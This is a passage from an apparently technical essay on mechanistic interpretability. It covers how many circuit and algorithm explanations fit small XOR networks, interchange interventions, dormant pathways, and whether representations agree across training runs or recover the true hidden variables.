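One common research strategy starts by locating the part of a network that performs a computation. Méloux and colleagues searched every circuit (a part of the network that connects inputs to output) and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to label each unit as a logic gate consistent with its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

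Some interpretations of this kind differ only in states that the network never enters. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit. The first two agree about every unit except the output. In both, the output unit receives two signals:

- P is 1 if the two inputs are equal.
- Q is 1 if the inputs are not both 1.

One interpretation treats the output as "not P", and the other as "Q and not P". They disagree only if P and Q are both 0. No input can produce this state, because P is 0 only when the inputs differ and Q is 0 only when both inputs are 1, so observation alone can't decide between the interpretations. But a researcher can create the state by running the network on the inputs 1 and 1, which makes Q equal to 0, and then replacing the activation of the unit for P with its value for the inputs 0 and 1, which makes P equal to 0 as well. If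 the output is now 1, "not P" is the better description, and if it is 0, "Q and not P" is.

The second research strategy uses swaps of this kind, called interchange interventions. The researcher starts with an algorithm, chooses units that might carry out its intermediate steps, and swaps in their activations from other inputs. A choice of units, called a mapping, passes if the network's output after every swap matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the main XOR network and found 159 passing mappings in total, with at least one for each algorithm. The interventions therefore didn't single out one algorithm or one location for it in the network. Comparing 159 with the earlier 45,543 doesn't show how many explanations the interventions eliminated, because the two searches covered different sets of explanations.

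The numbers rose quickly with the size of the network. For networks trained on a range of logic gates, the median results were:

| Units in each hidden layer | Explanations found from circuits | Explanations found from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

These figures leave out networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't produce a unique answer either. Training a network on more gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

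It is uncertain whether the problem is as severe in large models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. However, they had given those layers only three units each, so they were again searching a tiny network. A language model has far more possible explanations, but it also uses the same units for many more tasks, and the experiment with several gates suggests that this could rule out some explanations. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

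### When several explanations are good enough

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict or control what the model does. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which are based on different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and neither has to be the only correct one.

Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about what a successful intervention shows. Makelov and colleagues had warned that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway, a route to the output that the network does not normally use. The intervention would then change the output as expected but give a false picture of how the network usually works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanation found by their method still allowed people to predict and manipulate the network's behaviour. Both points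 can be correct, because an intervention can change behaviour predictably through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

The reply is convincing when the new situations resemble the tested ones. Someone who wants politer emails and has a steering vector that reliably produces them doesn't need to know whether it is the only such vector. The reply is less convincing for a monitor that has to work in untested situations. The two reporters in the vault example disagreed only outside their training data. Joshi and colleagues accept that methods judged by their usefulness have had successes, but argue that causal analysis is still needed to work out when such success should carry over to new conditions. They cite cases in which removing a circuit suppressed a behaviour in the original tests, but the result did not hold on different inputs.

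Current methods usually check the units included in an explanation, but a stricter test could also require evidence that the units left out make no difference. Méloux and colleagues think such standards could help, and they also discuss a proposal to judge explanations by several criteria at once. It is an open question whether either approach would leave a single explanation, and they consider the possibility that no realistic set of criteria would.

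### Agreement between training runs

Researchers can also train a network again from a different random starting point and see whether the same representation appears. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate two things that this might be taken to show. Let f and f′ be the representations that two training runs produce. A representation is statistically identifiable, up to an error ε, if any two successful runs satisfy

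‖f − h(f′)‖ ≤ ε

for some simple transformation h, such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden variables u that generated the data:

‖h(f) − u‖ ≤ ε

Two runs can meet the first condition, which requires them to agree with each other, without meeting the second, which requires them to be right. They usually share their training data, design and objective, so they can both be wrong in the same way.

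Nelson and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of separately trained models. For two copies of ResNet-18, the average mismatch was 38% of the width of the representation space when they aligned the copies only by reordering units and flipping their signs, 21% when they allowed rotations, and 17.5% when they allowed any linear transformation. For two copies of the language model Pythia-160M, the figures were 22%, 15% and 13%. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from the choice of axes. But the mismatch would be just as low if both copies had learned the same confound.

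Inferring correctness from agreement requires further assumptions. Nelson and colleagues assume that the hidden variables are independent of one another and not normally distributed, that the process that turns them into data roughly preserves distances, and that the network can reconstruct its input perfectly. They prove that under these assumptions, independent component analysis, a standard technique that looks for axes that are as statistically independent as possible, can approximately recover the hidden variables, except for their order and sign. Many variables that probes are meant to read, such as truth and compliance, are not independent in ordinary text.

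Independence is more plausible in cell microscopy. Biologists want to detect the effect of switching off a gene, but images from different laboratories, microscopes or experiments also differ for technical reasons. A model could represent these technical differences consistently in every training run. Nelson and colleagues applied independent component analysis to the activations of OpenPhenom, a large model of cell images, and trained classifiers to recognise altered cells. On batches left out of training, the average AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.07 for the six genes they tested. More than half of each gain came from a preliminary step that rescales the activations and removes correlations between them. The improvement suggests that the method partly separated biology from technical variation, but the researchers could not check this directly because nobody had measured all the technical variation.

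Labels can take the place of some of these assumptions. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, analyse a network that learns to predict labels from data generated by hidden variables z. They assume that the labels depend on z through a particular linear formula, and that the network's last hidden layer has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on. With ideal training, the activation is then

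h(z) = A z + ν(z)

where A is a fixed matrix and ν(z) is a part that the output layer doesn't use. As with steering vectors, the used part is determined up to some ambiguity and the unused part can be anything. If the layer has too few dimensions, the activations will generally be a distorted version of the hidden variables that no linear transformation can undo.

In the used part, each unit can still respond to a mixture of several hidden variables. Zhou and Klindt prove that these variables can be separated under extra conditions, for example when only a few of them are non-zero for any one input and the labels depend on them in sufficiently varied ways. But the theorem recovers only the variables that matter for the labels. If people label a model's answers by whether they find them acceptable, and that judgement depends on truth and compliance only through a fixed combination of the two,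 the labels determine the combination but not truth and compliance separately.
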